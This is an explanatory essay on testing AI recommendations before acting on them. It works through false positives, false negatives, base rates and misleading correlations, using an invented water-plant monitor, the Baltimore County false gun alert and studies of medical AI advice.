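# Testing an AI recommendation before acting on it: false positives, false negatives, incorrect assumptions and misleading correlations

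## What failure-scenario analysis asks, and a worked example to follow

Failure-scenario analysis is a way of testing an AI recommendation before anyone acts on it. A recommendation consists of a finding and a proposed action. The finding is the system's conclusion about the situation, such as that a scan shows a tumour, that an intruder has broken into a device, or that nothing is wrong. The proposed action is what the system recommends doing, which may be nothing. The people deciding whether to act suppose that the AI's analysis is wrong in one specific way, work out what they would be doing if they followed it anyway, and trace the consequences. A failure scenario is a written record of one supposed error, the resulting action and its consequences. Most scenarios involve one of four errors: the system reports a problem that does not exist, misses one that does, reasons from a false premise,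 or mistakes a correlation for a cause.

Failure-scenario analysis means asking, "If this analysis is wrong, what happens when we act on it?" A good accuracy score does not answer that question, because accuracy is an average over many cases, nearly all of them different from the one at hand. *BoardSafety* (Yang, Wang and Liu, 2026) tested six language models on whether various operations were safe for particular circuit boards. One pair of questions involved connecting the same 9-volt supply to two boards from the same manufacturer. The first board accepts 6 to 16 volts, but the second accepts no more than 5.5, so the supply is safe only for the first. The model Gemma-3-12B called both safe, although it had been given both boards' limits. It also had the best score in the whole test, 69% over 298 scenarios, and a user could not have learned from that score which board the supply would overload.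 The score is also less impressive than it looks, since a program that always answered "unsafe" would have scored 48%, and only four of the 24 combinations of model and prompt clearly beat that. These were small models, so we can infer little from their scores about the strongest current systems, but the problem with relying on an average applies to models of any size.

Accuracy also leaves out how bad each mistake is. *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (2026) tested 34 models on radiology questions. Two radiologists and a senior trainee graded every wrong answer option in 169 questions by its likely clinical consequence, without knowing which models had chosen it. They rated 28% of the wrong options low severity, 42% moderate and 31% high. Two models with the same error rate could therefore cause quite different amounts of harm,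 depending on which wrong answers they favour. The grades apply to test answers and not to real patients, but severity still has to be assessed separately from accuracy.

*AI and Human Oversight* (2025) attributes risk to the use of a system for a specific decision, not to the system itself. The risk depends on how much weight the AI's output carries against other evidence and on the consequence of a wrong decision, which covers the severity of the harm, its probability, and the chance that someone notices the error in time. A reliable system that triggers a shutdown by itself may therefore pose more risk than a shaky one whose output is one of five pieces of evidence. PAIR, Google's research group on people and AI, similarly advises designers to plan early for bad predictions and consider how false positives and false negatives would affect the user. Failure-scenario analysis applies the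 same thinking later, when someone has to decide whether to act on a particular recommendation. Accuracy still matters then because it affects how likely an error is.

### Where the practice comes from

Failure-scenario analysis is much older than AI. The chemical industry has long used what-if reviews, in which a group of experienced people goes through a process and asks what would happen if some part of it went wrong. The U.S. Department of Energy's handbook *Chemical Process Hazards Analysis* (2004, reaffirmed 2022) gives typical questions: what if valve X fails open, what if the seals on pump Y begin to leak, what if the supplier delivers the wrong material? The team works out how the process would respond. For instance, if corrosion breaks a cylinder of hydrogen fluoride, the gas escapes into the air and the equipment downstream eventually loses its feed, so the team might recommend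 asking the supplier how it inspects cylinders. The team records each question on a worksheet with its consequence, the existing safeguards and any comments.

The question about the wrong material addresses a realistic risk. At one of the handbook's example plants, which treats cooling water with chlorine, the supplier once sent a cylinder of phosgene, a poison gas. Maintenance staff there now test each delivery.

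US law has required this kind of review since 1992 for processes that use highly hazardous chemicals above set quantities. The rule, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* in the eCFR (the online federal regulations), names six methods, including what-if analysis and failure mode and effects analysis, which works through a system part by part. Whichever method the employer picks, the review must address the consequences if the safety controls fail. Before changing the process, the employer must also consider the technical basis for the change and its effect on safety and health. The Department of Energy warns that what-if reviews have little structure, so an inexperienced or badly organised team will probably miss things. These reviews also do not rank or quantify the accidents they identify. Failure-scenario analysis has both problems, though the four errors partly remedy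 the first by giving the team a minimum list to work through.

A second precursor is the permit to work, a signed document that states what job a crew may do, when, and which parts of the plant are safe. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) stresses in *Why are permit to work systems important?* that issuing a permit does not by itself make a job safe. HSE also counts failures in isolating plant, meaning closing it off from pressure, power or chemicals, among the main causes of leaks. HSE's *Permit to Work Systems* lists ways a major accident can happen, including wrong information on the permit, an unrecognised hazard and a crew not isolating the plant as the permit required.

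Deinkumo Liberty connects this tradition to AI in *The Real AI Risks are the Assumptions We Stop Challenging*, published in July 2026 by ISC2, a membership body for security professionals. He spent more than 17 years in safety-critical work on drilling sites before moving into cybersecurity. He recounts one maintenance job where the permit and the isolation certificates were all in order. The team still walked the line, comparing the drawings with the actual pipes, and found that someone had isolated the wrong process system. Had they trusted the paperwork, they might have opened a live high-pressure system. They stopped, suspended the permit, and isolated the correct system.

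Liberty thinks the bigger danger with AI is that people gradually stop challenging its answers. He would put five questions to any recommendation:

- What assumptions does it rely on?
- What evidence supports them?
- Has anyone independently challenged them?
- What would happen if they proved wrong?
- Who remains accountable for the decision?

The fourth question is the one used in failure-scenario analysis, though Liberty asks it only about assumptions. His article is one practitioner's opinion, and ISC2 prints a disclaimer saying so. The story is also a single case in which the check worked, so we can't infer from it how often such checks find nothing or miss an error. Still, it shows that a complete and consistent set of documents can describe the wrong pipe, and an AI's well-written explanation could fail in the same way.

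Government agencies give similar advice for operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical processes such as pumps, valves and power lines. In December 2025 CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* with seven partner agencies from six countries. One of the partners, the US National Security Agency, announced the guidance on 3 December and urged operators to keep a human in critical decisions and build in fail-safes (NSA, 2025). The four principles are to understand AI, consider whether it suits the job, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely.

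Under the fourth principle, the agencies say it is vital that operators understand the states in which an AI system can fail to give accurate and reliable results. Operators should know what false positives and false negatives to expect, and how the rate of false positives compares with that of true positives. The agencies' table of risks links kinds of failure to their effects on a plant. False alarms can cause unnecessary downtime and distract operators, and staff who rely on the AI may miss whatever it misses. An AI whose reasoning nobody can follow can delay the return to a known good state after something goes wrong. The agencies also judge that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such plants.

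This guidance is voluntary, as the agencies state in their disclaimer. It is written for organisations choosing and running AI systems, and it gives an operator facing an alert at night general principles but no procedure for handling that alert. More official work may follow. In April 2026 the US standards institute NIST published a concept note by Sheh and Stanley (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, for a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure that would cover OT.

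### The water plant, and the parts of a recommendation

In this invented example, a water plant runs its pumps through controllers, small industrial computers that start, stop and regulate them. Operators watch and adjust the pumps from a control room over the plant's network. An AI monitor examines network traffic and pump readings. One night it reports that an intruder has compromised one pump's controller, and it recommends disconnecting that controller from the network. Doing so would shut out anyone attacking through the network. The operators would also lose their remote view and control of the pump, so someone would have to go to the pump to see what it was doing.

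The recommendation appears on the screen as a line or two of text, but there is more behind it. The first step of the analysis is to break it into its parts.

| Part | In the water plant |
|---|---|
| Data | Commands reached the controller from a laptop that the monitor did not recognise, and the pump changed speed |
| Premises | The list of approved devices is complete; nobody is doing maintenance; the pump can run without the network |
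| Finding | The controller is compromised |
| Inferred cause | An intruder used the laptop to change the pump's speed |
| Proposed action | Cut the controller off from the network |
| Expected result | The intruder loses access and the pump keeps running under local control |

Each part can fail while the others hold. Suppose there really is an intruder, but the pump relies on a network signal for the storage tank's level. The finding is correct, but following the recommendation could still empty the tank or make it overflow. A team that checked only whether the alert was true would miss this risk.

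The premises are usually the hardest part to get at, because a system may not state them. CISA and its partners suggest that operators request outputs with clear documentation of how the system reached its decision. Liberty likewise values explanations mainly because they let people test the reasoning. Both seem right, with the reservation that the explanation may itself be faulty. In a sample of 216 explanations from the circuit-board test, Yang and colleagues found only 13.4% that picked the right rule and applied it correctly. Average accuracy on the verdicts themselves ran from 41% to 56%, depending on the prompt, so a fair number of correct verdicts probably came with bad reasons. (The sample did not have the same mix of cases as the full test, and another language model did the grading, so the comparison is rough.)

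### The four errors

False positives and false negatives are errors in the AI's finding. A false positive is a report of a problem that does not exist, and a false negative is a failure to report a real one. *When AI Gets it Wrong* (Alsayed, 2026) gives examples from pharmacy: a system that flags a dangerous interaction between two drugs that are safe together, and one that passes a combination that will harm the patient. False negatives outnumbered false positives by three to one in its ten simulated cases, but Alsayed assigned the system's outputs himself, so the ratio doesn't show how real systems behave.

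Comparing the finding with what is actually true gives four possible outcomes. Suppose the vendor of the water plant's monitor tested it on 1,100 recordings, each covering one controller for one day. Testers had deliberately compromised the controller in 100 of the recordings, and it was sound in the other 1,000.

| | Controller compromised | Controller sound |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor reports a problem | True positive: 90 | False positive: 10 |
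| Monitor reports no problem | False negative: 10 | True negative: 990 |
| Total | 100 | 1,000 |

Two rates summarise the table, and each comes from a single column:

- Sensitivity is the share of real problems that the monitor reports: 90 / (90 + 10) = 90%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of sound cases in which it raises an alarm anyway: 10 / (10 + 990) = 1%.

The monitor's overall accuracy is 1,080 out of 1,100, or about 98%. A monitor that never raised an alarm would have scored 91% on the same recordings and detected no compromised controllers. The chance that tonight's alert is true depends on sensitivity, the false-positive rate and the base rate, meaning how common compromised controllers are among all the cases the monitor examines, so neither of the first two figures gives that chance by itself. The base rate can't be estimated from the test recordings because the vendor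 chose their mix.

The testers knew which column each recording belonged in, but the operators know only the row. An alarm may be a true positive or a false positive, and silence may be a true negative or a false negative. An alarm about one device can also coincide with a false negative about another, so the team should consider both errors even when the monitor has reported something.

The other two errors lie in the reasoning that leads to the finding. An incorrect assumption is a premise, stated or not, that is false in the case at hand. A misleading correlation is an association, real or due to chance, that the analysis wrongly treats as causal. Either error can produce a false positive or a false negative. If the monitor's list of approved devices is missing a legitimate laptop, that laptop looks like an attack, which is a false positive. If the list still includes a laptop stolen last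 month, an attack from that laptop looks legitimate, which is a false negative. A monitor tuned on a year in which odd pump readings mostly coincided with storms might attribute tonight's readings to the weather and miss an intruder who struck during a storm.

A misleading correlation is arguably a kind of incorrect assumption, namely that an association reflects a cause. The two are still worth separating because people check them differently. Somebody can often settle a premise by looking it up or making a phone call. Testing a claim about causes requires a comparison, such as whether the pump also changes speed on nights when no laptop connects.

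Some wrong findings involve no identifiable error in reasoning, because a system that sounds an alarm above some threshold will sometimes do so by chance. Other failures fall outside the four errors. Alsayed has a separate category for wrong doses, where the proposed action is at fault. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025) follows failures through an invented air-traffic system that advises controllers on runway schedules. Its failures include outputs that the operator cannot understand or that do not arrive in time, which may do as much harm as a missing warning even when they are correct.

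For the alert at the water plant, the team might write down these four scenarios:

- False positive: nobody has touched the controller, and the operators give up their view and control of a healthy pump.
- False negative: the intruder has also taken over the workstation from which staff program all the pumps, the monitor reports nothing there, and the operators isolate one controller and treat the rest of the plant as clean.
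- Incorrect assumption: the laptop belongs to a contractor whose visit nobody entered in the maintenance schedule, and the operators cut the connection while she is halfway through changing the pump's settings.
- Misleading correlation: a dip in the power supply restarted both the pump and a maintenance laptop that someone had left plugged in, the monitor took the laptop's reconnection for the cause of the change in speed, and the operators isolate the controller while the electrical fault remains.

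The contractor and the power dip would both appear in the table as false positives, since neither involves an intruder. Writing them out separately gives the team specific causes to check, rather than just the possibility of a false alarm. The team can phone the contractor and look in the plant's electrical log for a power dip.

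## False positives: acting on a problem that is not there

The contractor and the power dip are only two possible causes of a false alert at the water plant, and the operators may never think of the right one. They can still estimate how likely a false positive is without knowing what might have caused it. When the problem is rare, an alert is often more likely to be false than real, even if the detector is good.

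### Why most alerts about a rare problem can be false

Suppose the monitor makes 10,000 checks at the plant, each covering one controller for one day, as in the vendor's test. In 10 of those checks, an intruder has compromised the controller. The monitor's sensitivity is still 90%, so it detects 9 of the 10. Its false-positive rate is still 1%, so it also raises an alarm in about 100 of the 9,990 checks on uncompromised controllers. The operators get about 109 alerts, of which 9, or about 8%, are true. Statisticians call this percentage the positive predictive value.

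In the vendor's test, 90 of the 100 alarms were true. The vendor had compromised the controller in one recording out of eleven, but at the plant the controller is compromised in only one check out of a thousand. The same monitor, which flags 90% of compromised controllers and 1% of sound ones, will therefore raise far more false alarms than true ones at the plant.

With *b* for the base rate, *s* for sensitivity and *f* for the false-positive rate, the general formula is:

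PPV = (s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

The numerator is the share of all checks that produce a true alert, and the denominator is the share that produce any alert. For the water plant this gives 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.00999), which is again about 8%. The next table shows results for the same monitor at different base rates.

| Base rate | True alerts per 10,000 checks | False alerts per 10,000 checks | Positive predictive value |
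|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 900 | 90 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9 | 100 | 0.9% |

Lowering the monitor's false-positive rate would help much more than raising its sensitivity. If the vendor raised sensitivity to 100%, the operators would get 10 true alerts and 100 false ones, and the positive predictive value would rise only to 9%. If the vendor instead cut the false-positive rate to 0.1%, they would get 9 true alerts and 10 false ones, for a positive predictive value of 47%.

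Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about systems that look for intruders in computer networks. He concluded that, on reasonable assumptions, the false-alarm rate is what limits their performance, contrary to what people in the field had thought. He estimated that up to 99.998% of what such a system examines is harmless. If the water-plant monitor faced a base rate that low, fewer than one in 500 of its alerts would be true. To make even half of them true, the vendor would have to cut the false-positive rate to about 1 in 55,000. In the journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson allowed that the necessary rate may sometimes be unattainable.

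Lecture slides on *Intrusion Detection* from the University of Texas at Austin give an example in which 1% of traffic is an attack and the detector is wrong 10% of the time. About 92% of its alarms are false. That is the same share as at the water plant, because attacks are ten times as common but the false-positive rate is also ten times as high.

This is why the advice from CISA and ASD's ACSC to compare false positives with the base rate of true positives is worth following. A vendor can truthfully advertise a false-positive rate of 1%, which an operator might reasonably take to mean that 99% of alerts are true. The operator is much less likely to misread a count of 100 false alerts for every 9 true ones.

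The 8% depends on a base rate that no real plant knows exactly. It is also an average over all alerts, and the operators may have reason to think tonight is unusual. If another utility reported an attack on the same model of controller this week, the 1 in 100 row of the table might apply, and the alert would be about as likely to be true as false. Trying a few plausible base rates therefore seems better than relying on one.

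An 8% chance is also no reason to ignore the alert, since the chance that this controller was compromised was only 0.1% beforehand. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every signal is expensive because so many are false, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes policies under which staff wait before responding. Whether waiting helps probably depends on why an alert was false. A chance fluctuation may not recur, but a laptop missing from the list of approved devices will set off the same alarm whenever it connects, so the operators would learn very little from a second alert.

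### What a false positive sets off

The most obvious harm from a false positive is an unnecessary action. The guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC includes a hypothetical assessment of an AI system that predicts generator failures, and the risk it lists is that staff replace equipment too early. In medicine, a false positive can lead to treating a patient for a disease she does not have, which exposes her to side effects with no benefit. A software team that patches a non-existent flaw may have to take a service down to install the patch, and the patch could break something that worked.

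Stopping and restarting equipment can also create new hazards. Suppose the operators isolate the healthy controller, and the pump stops because it needs the network. An abrupt stop can send a pressure surge through the pipes. Pressure then falls in the streets the pump supplies, which can let dirty water in through leaks. To restart the pump, staff have to raise the pressure slowly and make sure the controller has not gone back to old settings. They could make a mistake during this work, which would have been unnecessary if the controller had been left alone.

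Meanwhile, somebody is driving out to the pump and an engineer is reading network logs, so neither is available for anything else. If the real problem is an electrical fault, it gets worse while they look for an intruder. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that the distraction can also lead to further human error, so one false positive may cause a second, unrelated mistake.

A false positive can easily pass for a success, too. The operators isolate the controller, nothing bad happens, and someone records that they stopped an attack, even though nothing bad would have happened anyway. Unless someone examines the controller afterwards, the operators will count the alert as true and overestimate the monitor's reliability.

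Erbacher and colleagues (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argue that false positives deserve the same depth of analysis as true positives. If that analysis showed that 60 of the water plant's 100 false alerts came from contractors' unregistered laptops, registering the laptops would cut the false alerts to 40 and raise the positive predictive value from 8% to 18% without any change to the monitor.

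### How repeated false alerts wear down attention

People who have dealt with many false alerts start paying less attention to new ones, which is called alert fatigue. At the water plant, about 11 alerts in 12 are false. If alerts are independent of each other, there is a 42% chance that the next ten will all be false, and an 18% chance that the next twenty will. An operator who concludes from such a run that most alerts are false is right, which is partly why the habit of paying them less attention is hard to train away.

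Suppose repeated false alarms lead staff to investigate only half the alerts, and they are no better than chance at picking the true ones. On average they will then catch between 4 and 5 of the 10 compromises, when they could have caught 9. The vendor can still quote a sensitivity of 90%, but the monitor and its users together now have a sensitivity of 45%. The one-half is only an assumption, and the actual drop in attention will depend on the people, their workload and how long an alert takes to check. Still, false positives can produce false negatives in this way. The slides from the University of Texas at Austin also warn that frequent false alarms can lead people to disable a detector altogether.

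In Baltimore's city schools, false alerts far outnumber true ones. According to CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools*, 27 high schools there use Evolv, an AI weapons scanner, on 14,000 entries each morning, and roughly 30% of entries trigger an alert. That is about 4,200 alerts a morning, or some 155 per school, nearly all of them for things like laptops, cans and drink containers. The scanners detected no weapons in one school year and a single BB gun in the next. With so many false alerts, staff probably check the hundredth bag of the morning less carefully than the first.

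School officials in the city think the scanners deter students from bringing weapons. If so, true alerts are rare partly because the system works, and a low positive predictive value would be a poor measure of its worth. Checking a bag also takes fairly little effort. But repeated false alerts may still wear down the attention of the person checking. To prevent fatigue in their generator example, CISA and ASD's ACSC set a safety requirement that false alarms be rare, come with context and give the operator something to act on.

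Alert fatigue makes people respond too little. But even after many false alerts, people may still act on the next one, as a case from neighbouring Baltimore County shows.

### The false gun alert at Kenwood High School

On 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was outside Kenwood High School with three friends after football practice, waiting for a ride home. He had a bag of Doritos. The county's schools use Omnilert, software that searches their security camera images for guns, and it flagged him at 7:04 p.m.

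Omnilert's staff reviewed the alert first, then the school district's safety staff, and the two groups disagreed. In CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag*, an Omnilert spokesperson says that the image closely resembled a gun and that the company's personnel verified and forwarded it within seconds. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the executive director of school safety, a school safety manager and a police official who works with schools reviewed the alert and cancelled it by 7:06.

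That should have ended the matter, because under the district's procedure the safety office notifies the police only if it validates an alert. Principals also receive alerts and cancellations, but only for their information. At 7:17 Kenwood's principal nevertheless reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours. The first officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. Officers, many with guns drawn, ordered the four teenagers to their knees and handcuffed them. They searched all four, according to the students' later lawsuit, or one, according to CBS News, and found no gun.

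Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated why the cancellation had not stopped the principal, and The Baltimore Banner reported the findings. The principal had opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused to enlarge the image. Investigators thought someone zooming in on a phone screen could overlook the cancellation message. The principal said she noticed it only after she had watched the video, tried to contact safety staff and spoken with police, who had by then cleared the grounds.

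The four students' lawsuit, filed on 17 November 2026, gives a harsher version. According to International Business Times UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*, the complaint alleges that the principal opened the original alert more than ten minutes after the cancellation, took a screenshot and sent it to the school's officer. The students' lawyer told WMAR-2 News, in *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*, that the principal had overridden the cancellation. No court has ruled on the allegations. The difference matters because a clearer message might help someone who missed the cancellation but would not stop someone who chose to disregard it. In both versions, the people responsible for judging the image had already rejected it.

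The correction also either did not reach the officers who drew their guns or did not influence them. Ten of the 15 people who received the alert belonged to the police department. The lawsuit claims that the responding officers also had the picture but did not review it first. By then, a computer's uncertain judgement about one camera image had become a police report of a person with a weapon, and the uncertainty had been lost. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports that the Inspector General also found that the schools lose control over alert notifications once the police are involved.

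According to the complaint, the software gave the alert a confidence of 90%. But staff had received thousands of alerts since the district bought the system in 2023, and the Inspector General found that fewer than 1% of them required a call to the police. WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* reports the lawsuit's claim that more than 99% of the alerts were therefore false positives. That is a slight overstatement, since the software might correctly spot a gun that needs no police response, such as one on an officer's belt. Even so, anyone who took 90% confidence to mean a 90% chance of a dangerous gun was probably badly mistaken.

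The students' lawyer says that the county's schools get 12 false positives a day. The district counts 7,000 cameras and the Inspector General counts 9,500, so if the lawyer is right, each camera produces a false positive only about once every two years on average. Even a very low rate per camera can therefore give staff false alerts to review every day.

Omnilert and the district's superintendent at the time both said the system had worked as intended, and in a sense it had. The company says it sends anything that could be a firearm to trained people, because missing a real gun would be the worst outcome. Such a detector produces many false positives by design. Safety then depends on people reviewing the alerts correctly and on everyone else learning the result. At Kenwood, the district's review took about two minutes and got the right answer, but the principal acted without knowing the result.

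Human review can also fail at the first of these steps. Jacobs's *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* describes a false alert from ZeroEyes, a rival system whose human analysts are supposed to confirm each detection before notifying anyone. The analysts look at the same footage as the software, so an object that looks like a gun from that camera's angle may well fool both.

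The Inspector General found no bias in the software, which, according to the report, responds to moving objects and does not consider race. Allen, who is Black, had been holding an object at a slight angle near his hip, and investigators attributed the alert to the movement and position of his hand. Omnilert instead blamed the way the bag was lit. Allen's grandfather still believes race played a part and questioned whether the principal would have alerted the authorities if the students had been white. The finding about the software does not settle that, because the principal and the police acted on the alert.

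The district retrained its administrators in November 2025. The Inspector General recommended that it review how many people receive alerts, and that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees alerts in the same format. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which helps represent the students, says they are seeking damages and a court order barring such systems from the county's schools until there are adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. False alerts have continued. CBS News' *AI gun detection system triggers false alarm at Baltimore County high school* reports that police searched Parkville High School, in the same county, after another Omnilert alert, and that students had to move out of the way during the search.

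### Questions to ask before acting on an alert

Checking for a false positive starts with asking what else would be visible if the finding were true. An intruder who had changed the pump's speed would probably have left traces that the monitor did not use. For example, the program on the controller might differ from the plant's stored copy, or there might be an unexplained login. It helps to write down the expected traces before looking for them, because someone who already believes in the intruder can find something odd in almost any log.

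Suppose the operators compare the controller's program with the stored copy after every alert. Of the 9 compromised controllers, 8 have an altered program. Two of the 100 sound controllers also have one, because an engineer made a legitimate change and forgot to save a new copy.

| After an alert | Compromised | Sound | Share compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program differs from the copy | 8 | 2 | 80% |
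| Program matches the copy | 1 | 98 | 1% |

One comparison has split alerts that each had an 8% chance of being true into a small group at 80% and a large group at 1%. These figures are invented, and a matching program would be less reassuring if an intruder could hide the changes. But the example shows that a check is useful when its result usually differs between a compromised controller and a sound one.

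Checks that go back to the same evidence do much worse. The principal at Kenwood enlarged the picture, but that could add only limited information because the software had already misread that picture. Reaching the safety office would have settled the matter. For industrial plants, CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest training staff to check AI output against other sensor readings, such as vibration, temperature or voltage, or with their own senses. Someone standing next to the pump can hear whether it has changed speed. This would not reveal who changed the speed, but if the pump is running normally, the monitor may have had a bad reading.

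The team should then ask what harm the action would do if the finding is false. Operators who isolate a controller after every alert will cut off about 100 healthy controllers to shut out 9 intruders. That may be worthwhile if each isolation takes an hour of somebody's time, but almost certainly isn't if each one risks leaving a hospital without water. The action threshold, the point at which acting becomes worthwhile, also depends on the harm a missed intruder could do. For now the team can write down how long the operators would be without their remote view of the pump, who would go out to it, and how quickly they could reconnect a controller that turned out to be healthy.

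Working out how much disruption a false positive would cause may also reveal a less disruptive action. At the water plant, the operators could block the unrecognised laptop and leave the controller connected. They could then still monitor and control the pump, although an intruder with a second way in could continue the attack. If the laptop belongs to the contractor, blocking it would still interrupt her halfway through changing the pump's settings, so they should try to phone her first.

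## False negatives: relying on a clean result

Nobody inspects the pump when the monitor reports nothing, so a false negative can last until the damage becomes obvious. Misses also tend to go uncounted. Over the 10,000 checks, the operators investigate 109 alerts and find out which were false, but they have no reason to investigate any of the 9,891 clean results. If an intruder keeps switching a pump on and off until it wears out, the maintenance staff may blame the pump's age and never learn that the monitor missed the intrusion.

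### How much a clean result rules out

Of the 9,891 clean results, 9,890 concern sound controllers and one concerns a compromised controller. A clean result therefore leaves about a 0.01% chance that the controller is compromised, down from 0.1% before the check. With *b*, *s* and *f* as before, the formula is:

Chance of a problem after a clean result = ((1 − s) × b) / ((1 − s) × b + (1 − f) × (1 − b))

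For the water plant this gives 0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.98901), or 0.01%. The vendor could instead report that 99.99% of clean results are correct, a figure called the negative predictive value. Even a monitor that never raised an alarm would score 99.9% at this plant, because compromised controllers are so rare.

The monitor also misses one of the 10 compromises, or 10%, although that miss makes up only 0.01% of its 9,891 clean results. An operator deciding whether to drive out to a particular pump tonight, with no other cause for concern, can reasonably rely on the 0.01%. But for rare and severe harm, the share of compromises missed matters more, because the harm comes from the intruders who get through. If the plant added another 10,000 checks on controllers that nobody could attack, the chance of a problem after a clean result would halve to 0.005%, but the town would be no safer because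 the same intruder would still get through.

The 0.01% figure also applies only if nobody had a particular reason to worry. A clean result from this monitor divides the odds of a compromise by about ten, whatever they were before. If an operator has heard the pump making an odd noise and puts the chance of tampering at 20%, a clean result lowers it to about 2.5%. That is still about 240 times the ordinary figure, and probably enough to justify a look at the pump. A second clean result the next day may add very little, because if the monitor missed an intruder because he was using an approved laptop, it will miss him again.

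### When the finding is true but incomplete

In the cases so far, the monitor reports nothing and in effect recommends doing nothing, but a miss can also accompany a correct alert. Suppose an intruder has compromised two pump controllers and the monitor has a 90% chance of detecting each one, independently of the other. It will report both 81% of the time, neither 1% of the time, and only one 18% of the time. When it reports only one, the operators isolate that controller, confirm that someone had tampered with it, and have good reason to think they have dealt with the problem, even though the intruder still controls the other pump.

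This kind of miss is easy to overlook because the recommendation was correct but incomplete. Checking whether the alert was true would not reveal the miss, because the alert was true. The operators need to ask what else would be affected if the alert is true, and to give much less weight to clean results on nearby equipment. If an intruder who reaches one controller has a 30% chance of having reached the one next to it, a clean result on that neighbour still leaves a 4% chance that it is compromised, about 400 times the figure for an ordinary night. The 30% is invented, but any realistic figure would make the clean result far less reassuring than usual.

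Incomplete advice seems to be common in medicine. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) took 100 real cases in which a physician had asked a specialist for advice, and wrote ten variants of each. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions by how far the benefit outweighed the harm. The researchers used these ratings to assess the advice of 20 language models and four AI tools that draw on medical reference material. Depending on the system, the advice contained an error that could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of these errors were omissions of something the patient needed.

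Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of the cases, so even the worst system's advice was better than none. Prompts that encouraged complete answers improved the general-purpose models, which suggests that some omissions came from short answers rather than missing knowledge. The same prompts made the specialised tools worse. Experts judged the potential harm, and no patient followed the advice.

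A patient may not receive every step of a complete recommendation. In a randomised trial with 101 physicians, Wu and colleagues found that AI assistance improved the physicians' plans, but that physicians often left out valuable steps the AI had suggested.

### When the AI gives no answer

An empty screen can also mean that the monitor never made the check, perhaps because a controller stopped sending data. Operators can then mistake a missing analysis for a clean result. A study of clinicians gives some reason to doubt that a clear label such as "not checked" would solve the problem.

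Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, studied an AI that withholds some of its predictions. Such designs are meant to reduce automation bias, people's tendency to follow a computer's output even when it is wrong. The researchers recruited 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine US states and gave each nine written cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, the clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was contributing. A patient could have any combination of these conditions, or none. The clinicians then chose whether to give antibiotics, diuretics or steroids, the standard treatments for the three conditions.

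Every clinician did the first three cases without AI. For the remaining six, 125 clinicians saw all the AI's predictions, including the wrong ones. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of predictions likely to mislead them. The table covers only the conditions that the AI tended to get wrong.

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
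| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated without needing it (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatment but did not get it (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the AI's wrong predictions eliminated nearly all the extra overtreatment but none of the extra undertreatment. Clinicians left out 31 of every 100 needed treatments when they worked without AI and 42 when the AI deferred to them. That increase was statistically significant, but the drop in overall accuracy from 62% to 55% was not. Reducing overtreatment while leaving more patients undertreated may be a bad trade, since the researchers think undertreatment may do more harm in these patients.

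After the three cases without AI, the clinicians in the deferral group had to confirm that a deferral might or might not mean that the AI had predicted the condition. Some may still have read it as a sign that the condition was absent. The predictions left on the screen may also have drawn their attention away from the others. Undertreatment rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice and by 2 among those who had. The researchers did not test that difference, and the clinicians who had used such a tool were also older and more often physicians, so it's hard to say whether experience with the tools helped.

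The setup favored the AI in one respect, because the researchers already knew the diagnoses and used them to choose which predictions to hide, so about 89% of the hidden predictions were wrong. A real system would have to estimate which of its predictions were unreliable, and would probably do worse. On the other hand, this was an online survey, and because the cases without AI always came first, tiredness could account for part of the rise. I would still not rely on a "not checked" label alone at the water plant. The plant should assign someone to inspect any controller that the monitor has not assessed.

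### How often real systems miss problems

Measuring how often a system misses problems requires running it on cases where the truth is known. Alsayed's medication study, published in April 2026, did not do this, because he made up the AI's answers himself. His paper describes ten scenarios but lists only eight, six of them errors: three missed interactions, two dosage errors and one false alarm. These counts depend on how one classifies the dosage errors. In one, the system called an overdose safe, which is arguably a fourth false negative. In the other, it apparently called a safe dose high, which would be a second false positive. The simulation still illustrates how a missed interaction could hurt someone.

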